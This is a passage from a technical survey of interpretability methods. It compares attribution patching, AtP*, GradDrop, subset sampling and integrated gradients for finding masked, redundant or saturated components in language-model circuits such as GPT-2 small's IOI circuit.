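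Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean output is the extreme case, with a slope of exactly zero at the clean run. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ on the clean run and $q_i$ its probability on the patched run. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The derivative of the divergence with respect to the patched run's logit for token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$. Before any patch, $q$ equals $p$, so all these derivatives are zero, and so is every score that the backward pass computes from them. An exact patch can still detect an effect. If it changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.37.

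Researchers can easily run into this problem when they switch from exact patches to gradients. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence for exact patching as the least flawed metric they tried, partly because it works for any next-token task without a specified right and wrong answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers often use KL divergence to judge the finished circuit as well.

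Syed et al. and Hanna et al. describe the failure in the same way but avoid it differently. Syed et al. used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. Hanna et al. kept KL divergence as an option for EAP-IG, which takes gradients at blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the output no longer matches the clean one. The last of their five blends is the clean input itself, so it adds nothing to the score under KL divergence. Denoising also avoids the zero gradient if the divergence is still measured from the clean output, because the gradient is taken on the corrupted run, where $q$ and $p$ differ.

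A second-order term can also recover some of the signal. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) derives the leading term of KL divergence for small changes, which is quadratic and needs only first derivatives of the network. In the example with two answers, this term gives 0.22 instead of the true 0.37. But it can't correct the error from a saturated gate. If the smooth AND gate feeds straight into the logit difference, the first-order change in the logits from noising one input is about fifteen times too small. The quadratic term squares that error, so its result is about 220 times too small.

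### Sorting the failures

An exact single patch finds effects that the gradient misses because a region of the network is saturated or the metric is flat. These cases are exceptions to Nanda's argument that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails, which is true of masked inputs. A researcher can tell saturation from a flat metric by switching to the logit difference. The scores recover if only the metric was flat, and stay near zero if the flat region is inside the network.

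| Failure | First-order estimate | Exact single patch | Joint patch of the gate's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked input | near 0 | little or no change | large change |
| Linearisation error from saturation | near 0 | large change | large change |
| Flat metric (KL divergence at the clean run) | 0 for every component | change, unless the input is also masked | change, even if the inputs mask each other |

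## Do real language models contain such gates, and does it matter?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads of the IOI circuit while checking whether they had overlooked any copies of the three name movers. They knocked out all three and selected the eight heads that then had the largest direct influence on the output. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the name that would be the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

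McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's preferred token. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit and now lowered it less.

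Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open billion-parameter model, on a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in later layers showed it, but ablating one of these heads still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits. Self-repair therefore usually shrinks a single-patch effect without removing it.

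Some self-repair doesn't involve spare components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task to two "negative" heads, which normally lower the logit of the name that the name movers copy. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads lower that logit less. An OR gate is a poor description of this part of self-repair because nothing takes over the copying.

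The backup heads take over some of the name movers' role. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

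### One head and the rest of the model

Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied such dependence more systematically. Write $Y(C)$ for the metric after noising a set of components $C$, and $Y(\emptyset)$ for the metric on the clean run. They prove that

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C}\big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{M\})\big] + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T).$$

The first sum adds the single-patch drops. The second adds an interaction term for every group of two or more components in the set. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form about 67 million such groups, and single-patch scores don't determine any of their interaction terms. A faithfulness score likewise includes interactions among all the components outside the circuit.

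To see how large interactions are in practice, they patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names. The table gives each head's recovery under denoising, its drop under noising, and the difference between them, which is the head's interaction with the rest of the model.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
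|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |

(L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The induction and duplicate-token heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads use it to steer the name movers away from that name.)

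L9H9 behaves much like an input of an OR gate. It has the largest denoising effect of any head, but 89% of that effect disappears when the rest of the model is on the clean run. The last three heads behave like inputs of an AND gate, with substantial effects under noising and almost none under denoising.

These patterns have a large effect on which heads a researcher finds. Denoising ranks the four backup heads that most resemble name movers between 4th and 12th, but noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. Noising puts all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in its top 26, and denoising puts only one of them there. (Previous-token heads supply information that the induction heads use.)

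Much of the AND pattern comes from the choice of corrupted prompt. With three unrelated names, the prompt has no repeated name for the duplicate-token and induction heads to detect. It doesn't contain "Mary" either, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy even if a patch restores the signal that steers them. The model needs both the signal and the name to produce the correct answer, and denoising a single head restores at most the signal.

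If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead, both names are present in both runs and most of the interaction disappears. The rank correlation between the noising and denoising scores rises from 0.509 to 0.919 because this closer pair of prompts hides the induction heads that caused the disagreement. All four fall outside the top 26 under noising, including L5H5, which ranked second when the names were unrelated.

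Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain this by the sizes of the two changes that multiply the mixed derivative. Here, these are the change in the head's output and the change in everything that bypasses the head. Both are small when the prompts differ very little. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation is 0.996. For prompts that differ more, the correlation can be very low in larger models. It is 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for IOI and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a date range with a later year.

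### Ten heads in every combination

Measuring a component's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show which other components are responsible. To find out, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from the IOI circuit and ran GPT-2 small with each of their 1,024 subsets ablated. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. For each pair of heads, they computed the interaction in each of the 256 possible states of the other eight. They call the largest positive value the pair's synergy and the size of the largest negative value its redundancy, so an AND gate produces synergy and an OR gate produces redundancy.

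The strongest synergy was between the induction head and the four S-inhibition heads. It averaged 0.383 in units of logit difference, with a redundancy of 0.003. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, was between the duplicate-token head and the induction head, a pair with no synergy. Both results fit the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, in which the duplicate-token and induction heads supply much the same information and the S-inhibition heads can't do anything useful without it.

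Each score is a maximum over 256 states of the network, so the state in which two heads interact this strongly may be far from the clean run. A pair can also score highly on both synergy and redundancy. Pairs of name movers average 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, although Aghilar and colleagues describe heads with the same role as mainly redundant. The redundancy of 0.226 comes from a single pair. It looks less clear-cut in their extension to 26 heads, where the twelve pairs of duplicate-token and induction heads average 0.244 for redundancy and 0.198 for synergy. The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads remains clearer, at 0.475 compared with 0.045 for redundancy.

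Aghilar and colleagues also report that single patches almost entirely miss L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11. Their single-head score, which measures how much one head adds while the other nine stay ablated, is −0.052 for L9H9, −0.020 for L4H11 and −0.235 for L10H0, though the last value is not very close to zero. When the other heads are in the most favourable state, the same three add 0.534, 0.441 and 0.783.

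But these heads are easy to find with other single patches. In the experiments of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, L9H9 ranks first of 144 under denoising, and L4H11 and L10H0 rank 7th and 10th under noising. The results for L9H9 probably differ because the researchers restored different things. Denoising inserts the head's clean output, which contains the right name. Aghilar and colleagues let the head recompute its output while the S-inhibition heads were ablated, so it lacked the signal that tells the two names apart. Whether a single patch detects a head therefore depends on the state of the other heads and on whether the patch restores the head's output or only lets the head recompute it.

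### Logical gates or partial overlap?

The drops under noising show how close a pair of components comes to being a gate. The first three rows of this table show the ideal cases, and the last two use measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues.

| Components | Drop from first alone | Drop from second alone | Drop from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs of an AND gate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two components with no interaction | 1 | 1 | 2 |
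| Two inputs of an OR gate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L8H6 and L5H5, on IOI | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.79 |
| MLP1 and MLP2, on Greater-Than | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.11 |

The interaction between heads L8H6 and L5H5 is about halfway between no interaction and an AND gate. It is the strongest among the 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. All 36 interactions have the same sign, but the weakest has a magnitude of only 0.004.

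The MLP layers come from the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The metric is the average logit of the year endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its average over prompts in which the first year ends in 01. MLP2 overlapped with both MLP1 (interaction 0.216) and MLP3 (0.134). The original account of the circuit described the early MLPs largely as a chain in which each relies on those before it, and included no tests of them in combination.

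This is partial overlap, far from a full OR gate. The interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 is about a fifth of their joint drop, and patching one layer at a time identifies both but underestimates their combined effect. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues used each prompt's own 01 version instead of an average, the two interactions fell to 0.194 and 0.087. The overlap therefore appears with both kinds of ablation, though its size varies.

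Two heads can produce the same patching results as the inputs to an AND gate without being inputs to one. Suppose head A only passes a signal to head B, which passes it to the output. Noising either head destroys the signal, and noising both does no further damage, as with an AND gate. Denoising distinguishes the two cases, because restoring either head in the chain restores the output, while restoring only one input to an AND gate does nothing. Restoring either L8H6 or L5H5 alone recovers almost none of the output, so they do not form a simple chain. But when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names, the input still missing after one head is restored may be the name itself, so the two heads need not be inputs to the same gate.

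Some interactions fit neither gate. Switching on an input of an AND gate or an OR gate can raise the output or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Several components of GPT-2 small do both, depending on what else is active:

- The backup head L11H2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model, but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated.
- Restoring the name mover L9H6 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.085, yet corrupting it in the clean run also raises it, by 0.473.
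- Ablating all the heads outside the 26-head circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is ablated.

The backup heads also differ in how much they act as backups. Three of the four that most resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2 is closer to a masked input of an OR gate, since noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 once the name movers are ablated. Chen and colleagues sort the connections of trained models into AND, OR and ADDER gates, but given these measurements, each label is best treated as the nearest match for a particular pair of prompts and method of ablation.

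The ablation method matters because every ablation replaces the original activation with something else. Wang and colleagues rejected zeros as arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output, and zeros also gave noisy results. They used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. An ablation has to remove that information to reveal an interaction that depends on it.

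### What agreement with single ablations can show

Some practitioners doubt that missing these inputs causes much trouble. In their experience, gradient attributions almost match the effects of ablating components one at a time, especially with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path. They say this is why people use edge attribution patching instead of older methods such as ACDC. Another team compared gradients with one-at-a-time ablations, mostly on a hand-coded toy model, and noticed little difference. The usual objection is that gradients fail when a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, is saturated, but people who raise it admit that they don't know how often saturation happens in current language models. Attention scores can also be redundant with one another.

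Their experience is good evidence that linearisation error is often small, and it fits Nanda's finding that the estimates for individual heads in GPT-2 small were accurate. But it isn't evidence about how common masked inputs are, because both methods miss them and could agree perfectly even in a network full of them.

A model with output $p + (1-p)\,b$ computes an OR gate in multilinear form. If it also has a unit $n$ that connects to nothing, and all three units have the value 1, then the derivative of the output is 0 with respect to both $b$ and $n$, and setting either to 0 changes nothing. But once $p$ is set to 0, the output equals $b$, so setting $b$ to 0 as well changes the output from 1 to 0, while setting $n$ to 0 still has no effect. No score that uses only a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect on the intact model can distinguish $b$ from $n$. Gong and colleagues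 prove more generally that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can be identical in all three respects.

They also tested how well different scores identify the eight backup heads among the 141 heads that are not name movers. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Exact single ablation reached 0.603 and attribution patching reached 0.650. Two refined gradient methods, also computed on the intact model, did no better than 0.665. The exact measurement was slightly worse than the gradient estimate, and neither identified the backup heads well.

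When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked heads by how much their ablation effects grew, the ranking scored 0.941. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage at about the same depth, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. LayerNorm doesn't explain it either, since the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects when LayerNorm's scaling factors stayed fixed.

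It is still unclear how often masked inputs occur in practice, because most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models from six families. When they added heads to an incomplete circuit, the heads their method selected worked better than random heads in all eight models. The selected heads were mostly induction heads, a known type, and they outperformed the model's own next-ranked induction heads in only five of the eight.

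Researchers use small transformers compiled from hand-written programs as benchmarks because the right circuit is known, but these models are a poor guide to whether real language models contain AND and OR gates. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of them and found that 99 had essentially no interactions between a component and the rest of the model. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add up. An attribution method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without being tested on a masked input.

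## How much does AtP* repair?

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to catch important components that attribution patching misses, with little extra computation. It makes one change for each of the two sources of false negatives they had found. The first is that an attention weight can be saturated on the clean run. The second is that a component can affect the output along several paths whose effects nearly cancel, so that a small error on one path wipes out most of the estimate.

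Kramár and colleagues tested four models in the open Pythia family, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect and by the exact effect of patching each one alone, then looked for components that the estimate ranked much too low. In one test, the clean prompt asks for the country of Barcelona and the corrupted prompt asks for the country of Beijing. Plain attribution patching badly underestimated many components inside the attention heads of the 12-billion-parameter model. Patching many of these components changed an attention weight substantially, which suggests saturation.

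Neurons can saturate too, but Kramár and colleagues avoid much of the error, with no extra computation, by patching a neuron's value after its nonlinear function instead of before it. An exact patch gives the same result either way, but the estimate no longer passes through that function. Zhang and Wang measured both versions in Pythia-410M and found a median error of 35.2% when patching before the function and 4.3% when patching after it.

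### Recomputing the softmax

An attention head computes a query and a key at each position. The attention score from one position to another is the scaled dot product of the first position's query and the second's key, and a softmax turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes a single key, the weight on that key's position is a sigmoid of its score relative to the other scores.

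Suppose this relative score is 6 on the clean run and −2 after the patch. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.020, less than a fortieth of the actual drop.

The query-key correction computes this step exactly and uses gradients only for what follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the queries and keys, along with the clean attention weights.
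2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the metric with respect to each clean attention weight.
3. To patch a query, combine its corrupted value with the clean keys and recompute the softmax. To patch a key, combine its corrupted value with the clean queries.
4. Multiply the change in each attention weight by that weight's gradient, and add up the results.

Suppose the head attends to two positions, and the metric rises by 2 per unit of attention weight on the first and by 0.5 per unit on the second. When the patch moves 0.878 of the weight from the first position to the second, the corrected estimate is −0.878 × 2 + 0.878 × 0.5 = −1.32, while plain attribution patching gives −0.03.

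A naive version of step 3 would be slow for keys because each key can affect the weights at every later position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the work per head would grow with $T^3$. But patching one key changes only one score per query, and the other weights stay in proportion to each other. Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the growth to $T^2$. Correcting every query and key in the model then takes less compute than two forward passes. In the Barcelona test, this correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

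However, this correction only helps where a query or key feeds directly into the softmax. If a neuron in an early layer affects the output through a saturated attention weight ten layers later, its estimate still relies on the gradient through that later softmax. Zhang and Wang argue that most of attribution patching's error arises this way, downstream of the patched component, so local corrections can't remove it.

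Kramár and colleagues also propose a similar correction for connections into neurons. It estimates the change in the neuron's input, recomputes the neuron exactly, and uses the gradient from there on. For a connection into the smooth AND gate described earlier, this correction would estimate the full change of −0.987 in the gate's output when one input is noised, instead of −0.066. They worked out how much compute this version needs but didn't test its accuracy.

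Neither correction helps with masked inputs, and attention has its own versions of AND and OR gates. Suppose a query and a key are single numbers, equal to 2 and 3 on the clean run and both 0 on the corrupted run. The clean score is 2 × 3 = 6. Under denoising, restoring only the query gives 2 × 0 = 0, and restoring only the key gives 0 × 3 = 0, so the pair acts as an AND gate. The correction for queries and keys never changes both together, so it correctly estimates that each has zero effect alone.

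The OR gate appears when two positions carry the same information. If a patched key loses weight and the other position gains it, the head copies the same thing as before. The two terms in step 4 cancel, and the exact effect is zero as well. (*Interaction-aware backpropagation*, the approach of *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), changes the softmax gradient to deal with this kind of redistribution.)

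### Dropping one layer at a time

A component's direct effect travels along the residual stream to the output without passing through any later layer. Its indirect effects pass through later layers and can oppose the direct effect, as in self-repair.

Suppose that noising a component in a 12-layer model directly lowers the metric by 1, and that one later layer restores 0.9 of it. The exact single-patch effect is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of this compensation is 0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, so a 10% error on one path causes a 90% error in the total.

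GradDrop, the other half of AtP*, computes the estimate 12 times. Each time, it blocks the gradient through the output of a different layer, which amounts to holding that layer's output at its clean value. It then adds up the absolute values of the 12 estimates and divides by 11:

- Blocking the compensating layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate has size 1.
- Blocking the component's own layer removes all of its effects, so the estimate is 0. This is why GradDrop divides by 11 instead of 12.
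- Blocking any of the other ten layers changes nothing, so each of these estimates has size 0.01.

The total is 1.10 and the score is 0.10, ten times the original estimate. The score matches the exact effect only by coincidence. If the real compensation had been 0.99, the exact effect would have been −0.01, but the score would still be 0.10. The boost is also smaller in deeper networks. With 32 layers, the same component would score (1 + 30 × 0.01)/31 = 0.04. But GradDrop only has to rank the component high enough for somebody to run an exact patch on it.

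To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for three neurons that GradDrop had recovered. (In the example above, this ratio is 10.) The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The two large ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, though two of its indirect paths might cancel each other.

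### What stays hidden

Attribution patching's estimate is a sum over all the paths from a component to the output. If $s$ is the set of later layers that a path passes through, then

$$\hat{I}(n) = \sum_s \hat{I}_s(n), \qquad \hat{I}_{\text{drop }\ell}(n) = \sum_{s \,\not\ni\, \ell} \hat{I}_s(n).$$

Blocking layer $\ell$ deletes the terms for paths through that layer. This can uncover a large term that another term was cancelling, but it can't enlarge a small term. If every path from a component passes through a saturated gate, all of the component's terms are close to zero, so GradDrop has no large term to uncover.

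AtP* can slightly worsen an estimate that is already too small. Suppose an input feeds the smooth AND gate in a later layer and has no other route to the output. The input's estimated effect under noising has size 0.066. Blocking the gradient at the input's layer or the gate's layer reduces the estimate to 0, and blocking it at any of the other ten layers leaves it at 0.066. The AtP* score is therefore 0.060, while the exact effect has size 0.987.

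GradDrop can reveal effects hidden by later compensation, but not those hidden by parallel redundancy in a ReLU OR gate. In parallel redundancy, two inputs are on at the same time and feed a gate that needs only one of them. With the ReLU version of the OR gate, the only path from either input runs through the flat part of the gate, so the score is 0. In later compensation, a component writes directly to the output and a later layer adjusts to what it wrote. For example, if a component with value $a$ adds $a$ to the output and a later layer adds $1-a$, the output is always 1 and the exact single-patch effect is zero. The two paths have gradients of +1 and −1, so blocking the gradient through the later layer reveals the direct effect.

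| Component, under noising | Exact single patch | Attribution patching | GradDrop, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layer compensates for 0.9 (estimated as 0.99) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Later layer compensates completely | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| One of two active inputs of a ReLU OR gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input of a smooth AND gate | 0.987 | 0.066 | 0.060 |

(All values are sizes, without signs.)

A network's kind of redundancy can depend on how it computes the gate. The multilinear OR gate, $a + b - ab$, has the same truth table as the ReLU version. If $a$ and $b$ each write directly to the output and a later layer subtracts $ab$, each input has a direct path that the later layer cancels. GradDrop would give both inputs a score of 0.09.

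GradDrop also exposes only the component that a backup compensates for, not necessarily the backup itself. A backup that writes nothing on either run has an activation difference of zero, so its score is zero whichever layer GradDrop blocks. Sometimes GradDrop isn't needed to expose the main component. If a backup switches on only after a large change, the gradient on the clean run may not reflect the compensation at all. Plain attribution patching then scores the main component at its full direct effect, although an exact patch would show a much smaller effect.

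Kramár and colleagues also use the exact patch as the right answer, so a masked input with a score of zero counts as a correct estimate, not a false negative. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that single patches understate components for which later ones compensate, and suggest that GradDrop probably helps to some degree. But their procedure then verifies the highest-scoring components with exact single patches. The completely compensated component in the table would make the short list with a score of 0.09, then be dropped because the exact patch would show no effect. To benefit from what GradDrop found, a researcher would have to patch the component while holding the compensating layer at its clean output.

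### Patching random subsets

Even after both corrections, AtP* can miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a diagnostic that relies on exact joint patches. It works as follows:

1. Include each component in a subset independently with probability $p$. They used 0.01 or 0.03.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and measure the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
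4. For each component, take the average change for subsets that contain it and subtract the average change for subsets that don't.

Every run provides information about every component, because each is either in the subset or out of it. If components don't interact, the expected result is exactly the single-patch effect. Kramár and colleagues also work out what happens if components interact in pairs. Let $\sigma_{nm}$ be the interaction of components $n$ and $m$. The expected result is then

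$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}_{\text{subset}}(n)\big] = I(n) + p\sum_{m \neq n}\sigma_{nm}.$$

The AtP* paper aims to estimate the single-patch effect, so it treats the interaction term as a bias and keeps $p$ small. But for a masked input, the interaction term is the only evidence that the component does anything. Take an OR gate with both inputs on. Under noising, each single-patch effect is 0 and the interaction is −1, so each input has an expected score of $-p$. This is because a subset that contains $a$ also contains $b$ with probability $p$, in which case the output falls by 1, while a subset without $a$ never turns the gate off.

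The same formula gives $+p$ for each input of an AND gate under denoising when both inputs start off. Inputs that aren't masked lose a little credit instead. For example, under noising, an input of an AND gate has an expected score of $-1 + p$.

The signal is weak. With $p = 0.03$, about one subset in 1,100 contains both inputs of a given gate, and with $p = 0.01$, one in 10,000 does. The other patched components also add noise. A gate with three redundant inputs is far harder to detect, since each input's expected score is only $-p^2$, or −0.0009 for $p = 0.03$. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in the sum, for instance if a component feeds both an AND gate and an OR gate.

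A small score could equally come from a component with a small effect of its own. Changing $p$ would separate the two cases, because going from 0.01 to 0.03 should triple the score of a masked OR input and leave an independent effect unchanged. Kramár and colleagues found that values of $p$ above 0.03 consistently did worse at finding large single-patch effects. Someone searching for masked inputs would still have some reason to use larger values, although corrupting too much of the model at once would destroy the behaviour under study.

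The subset scores give an upper limit on the effect of any component that AtP* has missed. One example sets aside the 1,024 components that AtP* ranks highest. For each remaining component, a statistical test checks whether an effect of at least $\theta$ is compatible with the subset results. The limit is the smallest $\theta$ that the test can rule out for all the remaining components, at a confidence level such as 99%.

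A low limit is good evidence that no large single-patch effect remains, but much weaker evidence about gates. With $p = 0.03$, an OR gate whose two inputs together change the metric by 1 shifts each input's score by only 0.03. A researcher could therefore get a limit of 0.05 and reasonably conclude that nothing important is left, even though the discarded components still include a pair with a joint effect of 1.

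### What it costs and when to use it

Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects, including the passes used for the estimates. They compared attribution patching with exact patching in random order, with subset sampling, and with methods that patch fixed blocks of components and then search the most promising blocks. Attribution patching needed clearly fewer passes than all of these, and AtP* improved on it by finding components that plain attribution patching ranked very low. Results for a target of 90% of the top components, instead of all of them, indicated that AtP*'s remaining false negatives were a small minority.

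The query-key correction adds little compute, but GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer for each prompt pair, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, that is roughly as much compute as 33 to 64 forward passes. This is still far less than it would take to patch the model's 327,680 neurons one at a time at every position, but it is wasted if there are no cancellations to find.

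GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair. A component whose effects cancel on one pair will often get a reasonable score on others. The recommendations of Kramár and colleagues follow from this:

| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | AtP* | attribution patching with the query-key correction |
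| Neurons | AtP* | plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | exact patching, or blocks if there are too many | exact patching, or subset sampling if there are too many |

The AtP* paper expresses less confidence in gradients for whole layers because larger changes are usually less linear. For connections between components, it recommends leaving out GradDrop, because paths that cancel at the level of a component are separate connections, each with its own score.

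Most experiments in the AtP* paper used noising. On a set of 120 IOI prompt pairs, AtP* did noticeably worse under denoising, and the paper reports no satisfactory explanation. Masked inputs can't be the direct cause, because the exact denoising patches used for comparison also give them no credit.

Later tests by other researchers found smaller gains, but none is a full test of AtP*. Zhang and Wang report that AtP* reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, and for neurons patched before their nonlinear function from 35.2% to 33.8%. They wrote their own version from the paper's description, and their account of GradDrop doesn't match the original. They also didn't score queries and keys separately, which is where the original correction applies.

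Zhang and colleagues tested AtP* on the neurons of Google's Gemma-2-9B, where only GradDrop could make a difference. They ranked the neurons in a layer, replaced the top 256 estimates with exact measurements, and measured the average error that remained across the layer. Ranking with GradDrop instead of plain attribution patching reduced this error from 1.292% to 1.286% on IOI, from 1.725% to 1.721% on factual completion, and from 0.909% to 0.898% on subject–verb agreement. GradDrop took about a second longer per layer. Because the error is averaged over 14,336 neurons, finding two or three neurons that plain attribution patching missed would hardly change it, even if they were the ones a researcher most wanted to find.

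## What does integrated gradients recover, and along which path?

Attribution patching uses the gradient at one point, so a single flat region can hide a component. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points between the corrupted run and the clean run. Sundararajan and colleagues developed it to divide a prediction among input features, and interpretability researchers now apply it to internal components. Let $f$ be the metric as a function of the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and let $a_i'$ be the corrupted value of component $i$. Its score is

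$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + t\,(a - a')\big)\,dt.$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, every activation moves in a straight line from its corrupted value to its clean value. In the saturated example $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, $x$ goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the change in $x$, 2, gives 1, the whole change in the output.

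With several components, the scores always add up to the whole change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(a) - f(a').$$

This follows from the chain rule, because the terms inside the integrals sum to the rate at which $f$ changes along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It differs from the completeness of a circuit, because the scores can sum to the full change in $f$ even when the circuit built from them leaves out a backup component.

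### Moving one component

Suppose that only one component moves and the others keep their clean values, except where the patch itself changes them downstream. If $F(t)$ is the metric partway through the patch, the integral is

$$\int_0^1 F'(t)\,dt = F(1) - F(0),$$

which is the exact single-patch effect. The linearisation error disappears. For the smooth AND gate, noising one input now gives −0.987 instead of −0.066.

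Masked inputs still score zero, because their exact single-patch effect is zero, and taking more points doesn't help.

There is also little reason to compute this integral for a single component. Five steps need five forward and five backward passes, which take about as much compute as 15 forward passes, while the exact patch takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients saves computation only when many components share steps, which requires the components to move together.

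### Moving all the inputs together

Now let both inputs of a ReLU gate rise from 0 to 1 at the same speed, so that $a = b = t$.

- The AND gate outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2t-1)$. The gradient for each input is 0 until $t = ½$ and 1 after that.
- The OR gate outputs $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2t)$. The gradient for each input is 1 until $t = ½$ and 0 after that.

The average is ½ in both cases, so every input gets a score of ½. With the smooth gates, each input scores about 0.497. For the unit that is on when at least two of its three inputs are on, each input scores ⅓, even though patching one input at a time gives zero in both directions.

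Integrated gradients recovers the credit that attribution patching misses, but it gives each input a score of ½ whether the gate is AND or OR. A researcher therefore can't tell from the scores whether the behaviour needs both inputs or only one of them. The AND gate's gradient is all near the clean run and the OR gate's is all near the corrupted run, but averaging along the path removes this difference.

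### The link to the Shapley value

The Shapley value, an older method for sharing credit, gives the same halves. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. If the players join one at a time in a random order, each player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. Here the players are components, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the metric when the components in $S$ have their clean values and the others have their corrupted values.

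The game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to write this as an integral of gradients, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses to compute Shapley values. Let each player $j$ join independently with probability $x_j$. The expected payoff is

$$g(x) = \sum_{S}\Big[\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-x_j)\Big]\,v(S).$$

This is Owen's multilinear extension. For the two gates, it is the familiar $ab$ and $a+b-ab$. Because $g$ is a straight line in each $x_i$, its derivative is the expected gain from adding player $i$. When all the others join with the same probability $t$, that derivative is

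$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(t,\dots,t) = \sum_{S\not\ni i} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

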